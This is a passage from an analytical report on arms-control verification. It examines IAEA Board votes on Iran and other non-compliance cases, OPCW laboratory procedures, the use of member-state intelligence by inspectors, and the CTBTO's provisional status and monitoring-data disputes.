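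India voted for the resolution finding non-compliance, but its representative then said that such a finding was not justified. The Indian government said it had supported the resolution to gain time for diplomacy, since the text delayed the referral. This may have been part of the reason, but it does not explain why India voted for the referral itself in February 2006.

American officials linked the US-India nuclear deal to India's votes on Iran fairly openly. Tom Lantos, a senior member of Congress, warned in September 2005 that India would face serious consequences for siding with Iran. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi said the deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state at the time, later said India's votes were "coerced".

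After Congress approved the US-India nuclear deal in 2008, India had less reason to please Washington on Iran. It abstained in June 2022 and again in September 2026, when the evidence was considerably stronger than in 2005. A vote like India's in 2005 is almost no indication of what a government thinks of the inspectors' findings.

But the resolution passed by 22 votes to one, and it would have passed even without India's vote and any others that the United States might plausibly have obtained through pressure. That pressure made the majority look broader than it was. This still helped Washington, because a resolution supported by a leading developing country is harder to dismiss as a Western project.

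### Countries that the Board treated differently

Whether the Board is selective is a separate question from whether Iran broke the rules. Answering it requires other countries that hid nuclear work.

#### South Korea and Egypt

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was as high as 77 percent uranium-235, above the level Iran later reached. Scientists had also separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea had declared none of this at the time. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, called the failures a matter of serious concern.

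Egypt's case followed within months. In February 2005 the secretariat reported that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material, experiments and facilities, some of them connected with separating plutonium, and called this a matter of concern. In both cases the chair only summed up the discussion, and the Board did not find non-compliance or report the country to the Security Council. A year later both countries sat on the Board and voted to refer Iran to the Security Council.

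The usual defense is that the quantities were small and both governments cooperated. That would justify a milder response than Iran got, but the Statute has no exemption for small violations or cooperative states.

An older case weakens the defense. In 1992 Romania's new government invited inspectors to examine work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The inspectors learned that scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Although the amount was tiny and the government was cooperating fully, the Board reported Romania to the Security Council, for information only. In March 2004 it did the same with Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons program, and praised Libya's cooperation.

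The Board could therefore have reported South Korea and Egypt for information, a mild form of referral that it had used eight months before it dealt with South Korea. Such a report would have done little harm to either country. It seems to have mattered that Romania's new leaders did not mind a report that embarrassed Ceaușescu, and that Libya had accepted one as part of its settlement with Washington and London. South Korea, by contrast, lobbied hard against a referral. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that the Board had set bad precedents by making no finding in the South Korean and Egyptian cases.

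This is good evidence of selectivity, but not only by Western members. Egypt received a great deal of American aid but was also a leader among the non-aligned countries. Russia, China or any other member could have proposed a resolution on South Korea or Egypt and forced a vote, but none did. Hardly any government seems to have wanted a dispute over a country it got on with.

#### Syria

In 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. Syria then cleared the site and let inspectors visit only once. In May 2011 the secretariat concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

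Seventeen votes is less than half of the Board, and support was weaker than in any of the Iran votes in the table, as one might expect if governments paid attention to how certain the secretariat was. But South Korea had admitted its violations, so they were certain rather than "very likely". If certainty had been decisive, the Board should have been readier to act against South Korea than against Syria. The size of the violations was a reason to do the opposite, because a secret reactor is far more dangerous than a few milligrams of uranium.

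Cooperation probably explains these cases best. The Board referred Iran and Syria, which obstructed inspectors, to the Security Council as a rebuke. It referred Romania and Libya, which cooperated, for information, and it did not refer South Korea and Egypt, which also cooperated. This pattern is sensible because safeguards can't work in a country that keeps inspectors out.

Friendship with Washington predicts nearly the same results. Iran and Syria were American adversaries, South Korea and Egypt were partners, and Libya began cooperating as it made peace with the West. American adversaries also have more to fear from letting inspectors in, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A vote on an American ally that had stonewalled inspectors for years over serious evidence would separate them, but the Board has never had to hold one. Israel, the obvious candidate, never accepted safeguards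 on its whole program.

### Voting on access after bombing the sites

Iran's best argument about double standards concerns the Israeli and US strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. The two countries began a second round of attacks on 28 February 2026. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution.

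Of the two attackers, only the United States has a vote. It holds a designated seat on the Board, and nothing obliges it to recuse itself. Israel is not on the Board and can't be, because it belongs to no regional group. The OPCW keeps the accuser and the accused out of votes on challenge inspections. A similar rule at the IAEA might have changed the text of the September referral, but the referral would still have passed by 22 to three without the American vote.

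The Board's texts are the weakest part of the Western position. The IAEA secretariat's report of 4 June 2026 described the attacks in some detail, including damage about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, and acknowledged that they had created "an unprecedented situation". It also credited Iran with helping inspectors return to Bushehr that week. The Board's resolution six days later, which the IAEA (2026) published under the same title, repeated the secretariat's warning about lost access word for word but left out the attacks and Iran's help. The members' selective use of the report suited the sponsors and made the resolution less fair than the report.

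The Board has sometimes spoken out against attacks on nuclear sites. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Board condemned the attack within a week, and the General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel. The conference later adopted resolutions stating that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter and the agency's Statute, and the director general quoted them to the Board in June 2025. In March 2022 the Board voted 26 to two to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine because of the danger to nuclear sites.

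The Board has passed nothing comparable about the strikes on Iran. At the General Conference in September 2025, members adopted a resolution on the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, while Iran, Russia and China withdrew their own draft under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. Russia's support for the principle that nuclear sites should not be attacked is hard to take seriously while its army occupies Zaporizhzhia. But Russia's hypocrisy doesn't explain why the Board condemned its attack and not the strikes on Iran.

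#### The Western reply

The sponsors' main reply is that the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli strike, so the bombing played no part in the finding. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium at undeclared sites, mostly from work before 2003. Because such a finding obliges the Board to make a referral, the European Union called the September 2026 referral "a procedural step that is required" in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

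The argument is sound but incomplete. If the step was compulsory, it was already compulsory in June 2025, yet by the sponsors' own account the Board put it off at five successive meetings. The sponsors fairly described this as patience, but it means that the Board chose the moment for political reasons. It had done the same two decades earlier, when the secretariat reported Iran's breaches in November 2003 and the Board waited nearly two years to call them non-compliance because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran.

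The sponsors also went beyond the older finding. The September resolution expressed concern about missing information and lost access to declared uranium, bne IntelliNews reported. Both problems became much worse after the strikes. According to Newsday, a senior Western diplomat said that the June resolution was meant to "keep diplomatic pressure on Iran". That is an ordinary aim for a government, but it is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' description of the September text as "technical" with "one narrow purpose".

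Citing the agency, the four sponsoring governments said in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently kept inspectors out. Iran's conduct supports them. In the eight months between the two rounds of strikes, from late June 2025 to the end of February 2026, it refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites. It also signed an agreement on how they would return and then cancelled it. Some access had been lost much earlier, when Iran stopped allowing inspectors into its centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

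The June 2025 strikes also left 13 declared facilities untouched, three of them at Bushehr. Inspectors did not enter any of the other ten during the period the June 2026 report covered, although the secretariat itself had halted its work when the second round of attacks began.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that access was "materially impossible" during a war. His argument had some merit in September 2026, since the United States had destroyed five Iranian tankers that week, and a building free of radiation can still be dangerous for inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the director general, had himself said in 2025 that the first attacks led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspections (IAEA, 2025).

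Iran also had a reason for refusing that it could hardly state in full, which was that inspectors would have to learn where its 60 percent uranium was to verify it. The secretariat keeps such information confidential, but Iran had little reason to trust that it would not reach Israel or the United States, which had bombed the known sites and did so again in February 2026. This makes the refusal understandable but not lawful, because Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends it after an attack. If Iran finds the obligation intolerable, it can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, but it has not done so.

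So the reply works for the finding of June 2025 and less well for what came afterwards. Iran was already in breach before the strikes. Later resolutions mixed that breach with problems that one of their sponsors, the United States, had helped to cause, and they didn't mention the strikes. Acknowledging the strikes would not have weakened the sponsors' evidence, and the omission is probably the clearest sign of American influence on the texts.

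### What the strikes did to the Board's standing

Support for the Board's resolutions rose after the strikes, from 19 votes before the second round of attacks to 23 in September. Opposition stayed at three, and even governments that disliked the resolutions abstained rather than vote against them. These votes suggest that the Board's members did not share the view of Iran's mission in Vienna, which said after the June 2026 vote that the agency had been "instrumentalized by warmongers".

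These are the views of the Board's 35 member governments, but the Board also needs the cooperation of the country it is judging. The strikes badly damaged that cooperation. Before June 2025 inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and had verified nearly all of its 60 percent uranium. By September 2026 they had no access to any declared site. The referral is unlikely to change this, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in an interview for *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026).

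Other governments in disputes with stronger countries may also draw lessons from Iran's case. Declaring its sites and admitting inspectors did not protect Iran from attack, and the Board did not object afterwards. But years of evasion had also left Iran with few defenders when the bombing started. It is too early to know which lesson will influence those governments more. Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the first strikes, and inspectors were due there on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Fifteen months later, Iran had still not told the agency exactly where the plant was.

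## Reliance on member states' laboratories and intelligence

When a government keeps inspectors out, as Iran has since June 2025, the inspectors have to rely more on other governments' satellites and spies. When inspectors do get in and take a sample, a laboratory that belongs to a member state often analyses it. The laboratory doesn't choose the sample, and a second laboratory can check its result. Relying on intelligence carries different risks, because the agency supplying it chooses what to hand over and often won't say how it got it.

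### How the OPCW handles a sample

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state's own staff usually take samples while inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse the samples on site if they can. The inspected state may keep a portion or a duplicate, so it can run its own tests and challenge a result it thinks is wrong. The annex also lets inspectors take control samples from neighbouring areas after an alleged attack, to help them tell which chemicals were already present.

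If the sample has to leave the country, inspectors put it in a container with a tamper-evident seal and record everyone who handles it. At the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague, staff check the seal and split the sample. They add a blank, which is similar material without the suspect chemical, and a control to which they have added a chemical themselves. The Director-General picks at least two designated laboratories, and each gets a set of vials without being told which came from the site. The laboratories report separately and return any unused material. The secretariat compiles their results and describes their equipment and methods in its report.

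A control from one of these sets caused a public dispute in 2018. Britain had asked for help after Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned. According to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018), four designated laboratories analysed the samples and confirmed the nerve agent that Britain had identified. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had also found signs of BZ, an incapacitating agent. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported him as saying that NATO countries had stocked BZ and that Russia had never developed it.

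Ahmet Üzümcü, the director-general, replied that the OPCW's laboratory had put a BZ precursor in the control sample, and that the precursor had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. He said in a statement quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) that both laboratories that received the control had reported the precursor. The result Lavrov publicized was therefore evidence that the laboratories were accurate. Üzümcü also said the result was already in the full report, which the secretariat had finished before Lavrov spoke. This counts against the possibility that the secretariat invented the control afterwards.

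### How laboratories qualify

A designated laboratory must normally take a proficiency test every calendar year. To count as successful, it needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Conference slides by Atas show that each participant receives two sets, each containing a sample, a blank and a control. The most recent environmental test ran from October 2025 to March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

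Member states' laboratories also help to run the tests. For the 2026 test on biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, the secretariat chose a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). With the work split this way, neither government could easily rig the grades without the other noticing.

The grades measure skill, though, and a skilled laboratory can still report false results. The laboratory of Russia's State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, got an A in each of its last three tests.

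### Seibersdorf and the IAEA's network

The IAEA does more of the work itself. Its Safeguards Analytical Laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, has separate facilities for nuclear material and environmental samples. The agency tests nuclear material to check a state's accounts, and environmental samples to look for work the state never declared. Inspectors collect many of the environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which pick up uranium particles too small to see. The agency replaces the labels with codes before it sends the cloths out.

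The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 26 qualified laboratories in the network to which Seibersdorf belongs, spread across 13 countries and the European Commission, and describes regular exercises in which the agency compares their results. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL)*, which dates from when the network had 25 laboratories, reports that Seibersdorf analysed nearly all the nuclear material samples but had capacity for no more than a fifth of the environmental ones. The agency therefore depends on national laboratories most heavily for environmental samples, which are the most likely to expose a secret program.

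At least one important set of results went against American suspicions. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and the United States took them as a sign of secret enrichment. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan supplied some parts for comparison, and the results mostly supported Iran's explanation.

### Where the laboratories are

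In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, most of which belong to armed forces or defence ministries. Four were suspended. Judging by the published grades, these were one of India's two laboratories and those in Japan, Poland and Romania. The table compares the OPCW's list with the IAEA's network in August 2025, which also includes European Commission laboratories.

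| Group | OPCW designated laboratories | Countries in the IAEA network |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 14: Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States (2) | Canada, Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, United Kingdom, United States |
| Other US treaty allies | 4: Australia, Japan, South Korea (2) | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
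| Other countries | 11: Brazil, China (2), India (2), Iran, Pakistan, Russia (2), Singapore, Switzerland | Brazil, China, Russia |

Neither list includes a laboratory in Africa. The OPCW designated an Algerian police laboratory in July 2024 (OPCW, 2024), but it was no longer listed in March 2026. Designation requires expensive instruments and years of practice, so the distribution of laboratories partly reflects which countries can afford it.

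### What the procedures can and cannot exclude

The procedures make it hard for one laboratory to fake a result. A laboratory that wanted to report sarin falsely would have to guess which vial held the real sample and hope that a second laboratory made the same false report. One that wanted to hide sarin would have a similar problem. After a well-publicised attack, a chemist might well recognise the real sample, but the second laboratory's result would still have to match.

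Two laboratories from the same alliance could in principle collude. If the Director-General drew two at random from the 25 that were not suspended, there would be a 35 percent chance that both were in countries allied with the United States. If four were drawn, the chance that all were in such countries would be about 11 percent. The Director-General can instead choose laboratories from rival countries, but outsiders can't check whether this happens. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* page says the organization does not disclose which laboratories work on which case. For Kafr Zeita, the OPCW reported only that its investigators had approached four designated laboratories and a forensic institute. Secrecy makes it harder for governments to pressure a laboratory, but it also leaves the OPCW less able to answer accusations of bias. The OPCW could publish the mix of countries after a case closes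 without saying which laboratory found what.

Careful laboratory work cannot fix a problem that arose before inspectors sealed the sample. Two honest laboratories will agree about what is in contaminated soil even if someone planted it. Certification also does not cover the interpretation of results, which was the subject of most of the argument over Douma.

Certification also helps less when the question is where a chemical came from, because a laboratory could get an A for identifying sarin without being tested on how well it matches one batch to another. *Collateral Damage?* (Hart and Trapp, 2018) describes press reports that designated laboratories had matched sarin from the attacks on Ghouta in 2013 and Khan Sheikhoun in 2017 to an ingredient that Syria handed over in 2014. This was strong evidence against the Syrian government, and Russia disputed it. Governments agreed that better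 forensic methods were desirable, but the methods, reference standards and criteria for accepting a match were still under development.

### Why inspectors need intelligence

Laboratory analysis can't show inspectors where to take a sample, and routine inspections don't cover a plant that a state hasn't declared. In June 1991, with the help of American intelligence, IAEA inspectors in Iraq found a convoy carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. They photographed it while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. If the inspectors had visited only declared sites, they would probably have missed the program, as the IAEA had before the Gulf War.

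Intelligence is most convincing when it agrees with something the inspectors found themselves. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs revealed two sites that seemed to hold the undeclared waste. In February 1993 the secretariat showed the photographs to the Board, which backed a demand for access. North Korea objected to the use of another country's intelligence and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sample results had already given the Board reason to doubt North Korea's account, so it did not have to rely on the photographs alone.

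### Espionage through the inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, depended on governments for nearly everything. They lent it most of its experts and kept paying their salaries, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. When Iraq kept hiding documents and equipment, UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi radio traffic to learn who was moving them. Such interception was aggressive for a UN body, but it served UNSCOM's mandate.

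In early 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence, without UNSCOM's knowledge, had hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system and used it for years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A few weeks before the first press reports about spying, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security units that inspectors had been tracking.

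Iraq had long said that the inspectors were spies, and this was partly true. Most governments had treated the claim as an excuse for obstruction, and it was that too, since Iraq had been concealing things. The spying made UNSCOM impossible to defend and helped keep inspectors out of Iraq until November 2002, although Iraq had already stopped cooperating before the spying was reported. In the meantime Western governments came to believe, wrongly, that Iraq had rebuilt its arsenal, and there were no inspectors in the country to correct them.

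In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff were employed and paid by the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a government that suggests a site can learn a good deal from whether inspectors go there and what they report.

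### The forged Niger documents

In 2002 the United States obtained letters and contracts that seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. The IAEA asked for the evidence in December, and the United States handed over copies in February 2003, about six weeks before the invasion.

Jacques Baute, who led the agency's nuclear inspections in Iraq, found the problems quickly, largely by searching the internet. A letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited the wrong constitution. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and reported no sign of a revived nuclear program.

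This case is the best evidence that a secretariat can resist a powerful member's intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that a secretariat could do so often. These forgeries contained mistakes that anyone could find by checking public records, and a competent forger would have avoided them. Inspectors can also test only what a government agrees to show them, and Britain did not share the separate intelligence it said it had about Iraq and Niger with the agency.

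### Iran's weapons documents

In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that it said came from an Iranian laptop. They described tests of high explosives and a redesign of a missile's nose cone, apparently to hold a nuclear warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency had trouble settling the matter because its sources would not let it give Iran copies of much of the material, so Iran had to answer accusations that it could not fully read. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, complained about this restriction.

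By November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten member states, along with its own interviews, procurement records and satellite images, and judged it credible overall. The number of states is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because allied intelligence services share material and several may have been repeating one source. The agency's own interviews and records were better corroboration because they did not come through those services.

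In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons-related work until the end of 2003 and that some activities continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and the agency found no credible signs of it after 2009. This supported much of the accusation but not the claim that Iran was still working on a bomb.

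In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from an archive of Iran's old nuclear program. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material on television that April, eight days before the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, a move he had long wanted. Israel's obvious motive was a reason for suspicion, but it also supplied locations that inspectors could test. Netanyahu publicly named a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district, where inspectors took samples in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2020, after Iran had refused access for months, they found more at two other undeclared sites. Iran suggested that somebody might have contaminated the sites to incriminate it, but gave the agency no convincing evidence.

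Those particles were central to the Board's finding of non-compliance in June 2025. Israel, which attacked Iran the next day, had supplied leads that helped produce the finding, although the samples supported those leads. Iran could therefore have violated its obligations and still be right that an enemy had helped choose what the inspectors examined.

### The Syrian reactor

Governments can also withhold intelligence until it is nearly useless. The Syrian site at Dair Alzour became public only after Israel bombed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for keeping the information from his inspectors.

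Because the building no longer existed, the agency had to rely on other governments' photographs of it. In June 2008 inspectors found uranium particles at the site, which Syria said had come from Israeli munitions. The Jerusalem Post reported that Assad's government maintained the site had been a conventional military base. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, but it could not establish anything more for over a decade.

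In 2024 inspectors took samples at three places connected with the site. One had uranium particles of a kind that comes from turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). After Assad fell, the new government opened the sites, and in August 2026 inspectors excavated the ruins. Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* reported that Rafael Grossi said the work "validates the long-standing evaluation" that Syria had been building a reactor in secret.

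In September 2026 the agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction. It also confirmed about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 of them already in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). That much uranium metal would be extremely hard to plant. Grossi said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

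The intelligence was therefore right, but proving it took 19 years. If Israel or the United States had told the agency before the bombing, inspectors could have asked to see the building intact. Syria might have refused or used the delay to hide equipment, and Israel evidently preferred not to take that risk.

### The rules on accepting intelligence

Under the IAEA's Statute, members should give the agency information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so governments decide what to share. In 1992, after the agency had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the Board reaffirmed its right to make special inspections at undeclared sites. The secretariat has since used information from governments when deciding where to ask for access. No rule obliges the secretariat to say who supplied a tip or to show the accused state the original material.

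The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't mention national technical means. Its rules for challenge inspections require a state requesting one to present its information. This discourages frivolous accusations, but also deters governments whose evidence would expose a spy. Investigations of chemical attacks in Syria have been less formal. The OPCW's investigators ask governments for information but can't compel anyone to provide it, so they get only what each government is willing to share.

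The test-ban treaty has the most explicit rules on using member states' intelligence. Article IV lets members use information from national technical means if they obtained it in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. A request for an on-site inspection may rest on data from the International Monitoring System, "relevant technical information" from national means, or both. Satellite pictures and a country's own seismic readings would qualify, but a spy's report or a stolen archive could not support a request by itself. If the IAEA had worked under this rule, the archive Israel took from Tehran might have been inadmissible, and inspectors might still not have found the uranium particles.

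### Who chooses the target

A verification body would miss most undeclared sites without tips from member states, but accepting tips lets the states that supply them choose the targets, even if every tip is true. For example, imagine that ten countries each have a secret weapons site and only one government has good spy satellites. Five of the countries are its friends and five are its enemies. If it reports only its enemies, honest inspectors will confirm five violations and never hear about the other five. Better laboratories or stricter checks on documents would not help, because all five reports are true.

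The IAEA would get a less one-sided picture if more states, with different adversaries, gave it intelligence. Russia and China also have satellites and spies, and could give the agency information about American allies. The agency also now buys commercial satellite images, which it can choose directly from a provider's online catalogue, and searches trade data and open sources, partly with machine learning. This makes it less dependent on governments than it was in 1993, although many of the sharpest commercial satellites belong to American companies that need a licence from the US government.

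Satellite images also have limits. Commercial satellites had photographed the Syrian site before 2007, but the builders had disguised the reactor with false walls and a false roof, and the inspectors had no particular reason to look there without a tip.

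## The test-ban organization's provisional status and disputes over its data

An underground nuclear explosion is harder to conceal than a reactor because seismometers thousands of kilometers away can record it. But the CTBTO's staff can't inspect the site of a suspicious tremor because the test-ban treaty is not in force.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The test-ban treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The list was meant to bring in every country that might be able to build a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which required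 65 ratifications from any states, the test-ban treaty would have been in force within about five years.

Nine of the 44 ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force are missing: those of China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed it, and those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and the Trump administration has declared that it will not ask the Senate to reconsider, according to the Arms Control Association. Osugi (2026) writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that diplomats long expected American ratification to lead the other holdouts to follow one after another, but nobody has been able to test this.

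Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, a step President Vladimir Putin presented as matching the American position. The withdrawal raised the number of ratifications the treaty still needs to take effect from eight to nine. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that the Russian government blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. Russia nevertheless remains a signatory and continues to run monitoring stations. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a training course for Russian station operators at Dubna that year, and work on renewing stations at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino.

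A state that signs a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, even before ratifying it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), the five permanent members of the Security Council said in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the test-ban treaty, and the Council recognized their statement in Resolution 2310. But under the general law of treaties, a signatory's duty ends once it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A US administration that has ruled out ratification is arguably close to doing so.

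### What the Preparatory Commission may do

The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty to take effect. It may build and run monitoring stations, process their data, train people and hold exercises. According to Mayhew and Höfter, it can also call an emergency meeting if a nuclear bomb is tested.

Monitoring is only one of the treaty's four ways of checking compliance. The others are a procedure for asking a state to explain a suspicious event, on-site inspections, and voluntary measures such as giving notice of large chemical explosions. None of these three is available until the treaty is in force.

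Inspectors have never been allowed to carry out a real inspection, but the Commission can rehearse one. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, held an exercise in Namibia, the first full one since 2014. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Kommersant that the organizers had planted physical evidence for one team to find, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection.

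The CTBTO's provisional status probably also accounts for some of its relative calm, because it leaves member states with little to decide. The organization has no Executive Council yet, so there are no votes on whether a state has broken the treaty and no contested elections like those Russia has repeatedly lost at the OPCW.

### Who holds the data and who judges them

Each station belongs to its host state, whose own people usually operate it. A seismometer records the ground's movement and sends the signal to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there matches signals from different stations to determine where and when an event happened, and analysts check the result. The center passes the raw data and its analysis to the signatories, which make the final judgment on what the event was.

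Anyone who suspected the test-ban organization's analysts in Vienna of hiding an explosion could rerun the analysis with the same data. This protects the organization from one of the worst accusations against the OPCW, that staff alter findings. Outside chemists could not rerun the OPCW's analysis in this way during the dispute over Douma.

Governments have equal access to the data but differ in their ability to judge it. A country without seismologists has to rely on someone else's analysis, and the governments with the best seismologists include those most likely to accuse one another. The CTBTO has been trying to narrow this gap, and since 2022, 17 signatories have set up or revived national centers to analyze the data. Independent scientists still have limited access. At the end of 2025, 60 users in 13 countries held contracts for it.

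The staff can still comment publicly on some events. In September 2025 Floyd said that the monitoring system had helped debunk claims that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025). It was useful for a neutral official to say this, and no government had to vote on it first. The system also recorded all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, but North Korea announced those itself. This design faces a harder case when one government calls an event a nuclear test and another denies it, especially if the event is very small.

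### The Russian stations that went silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American officials said it happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. On 10 August the Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov, which sample the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data to the test-ban organization in Vienna. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August.

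The operators told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business and that sending data was voluntary. By 20 August Bilibino and Zalesovo were transmitting again and sending the data from the missing days.

Four stations failed within five days, just when the wind might have been carrying evidence of a military accident, which is much harder to attribute to chance than a fault at one remote station. The most likely explanation is that Russia wanted to keep foreigners from working out what had been in the missile. Russia would then have been hiding a military secret rather than a treaty violation, since nobody has shown that the accident was a nuclear test.

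Ryabkov's legal argument was stronger than his colleagues' technical one. The treaty would oblige its members to send the data, but it binds no state while the organization remains provisional. The damage was limited because stations in other countries kept working, and a state can't switch off stations outside its territory. A network with several stations around each suspect area is therefore better protection than a promise from any one host country.

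### Delays over the Chinese stations

China took far longer than most hosts to bring its stations into the monitoring system. The CTBTO certified the first one in December 2016, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature. Data from China's certified stations stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019.

The US State Department's 2020 compliance report described the interruption in data from China's monitoring stations as China blocking the flow, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a commentary from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. The CTBTO gave a more routine explanation, that the interruption came between the end of the testing phase and the signing of contracts to operate the stations. Both accounts could be right, since a government could hold back data by deliberately delaying a contract.

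The organization certified another Chinese station in 2025, one that detects very low-frequency sound, and it was renewing seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou.

The United States also complains about where China allows seismic stations. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that China had refused to allow them as close to Lop Nur, its old test site in Xinjiang, as the United States allows them to its site in Nevada, the Star Tribune reported. Distance matters because small explosions are much easier to identify from nearby.

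### Tests too small to detect

The treaty bans "any" nuclear explosion but does not define the term. Its negotiators understood the ban to cover every experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small the yield. It therefore allows subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction, but not supercritical ones, which do start one. A supercritical experiment can release so little energy that a steel chamber contains it and a distant seismometer would record nothing. The Hoover Institution notes that Russia and China have never said whether their test moratoria follow this zero-yield standard.

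The United States has accused Russia of supercritical tests for years. It repeated the accusation in its annual compliance report in April 2025 but did not accuse China of a test there, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Russia denies the accusation. The state news agency TASS has reported that the CTBTO "confirmed Russia's compliance" after an American accusation in 2019. The CTBTO's network can't detect experiments that small, so the organization could not have confirmed Russia's compliance or supported the American charge.

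### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

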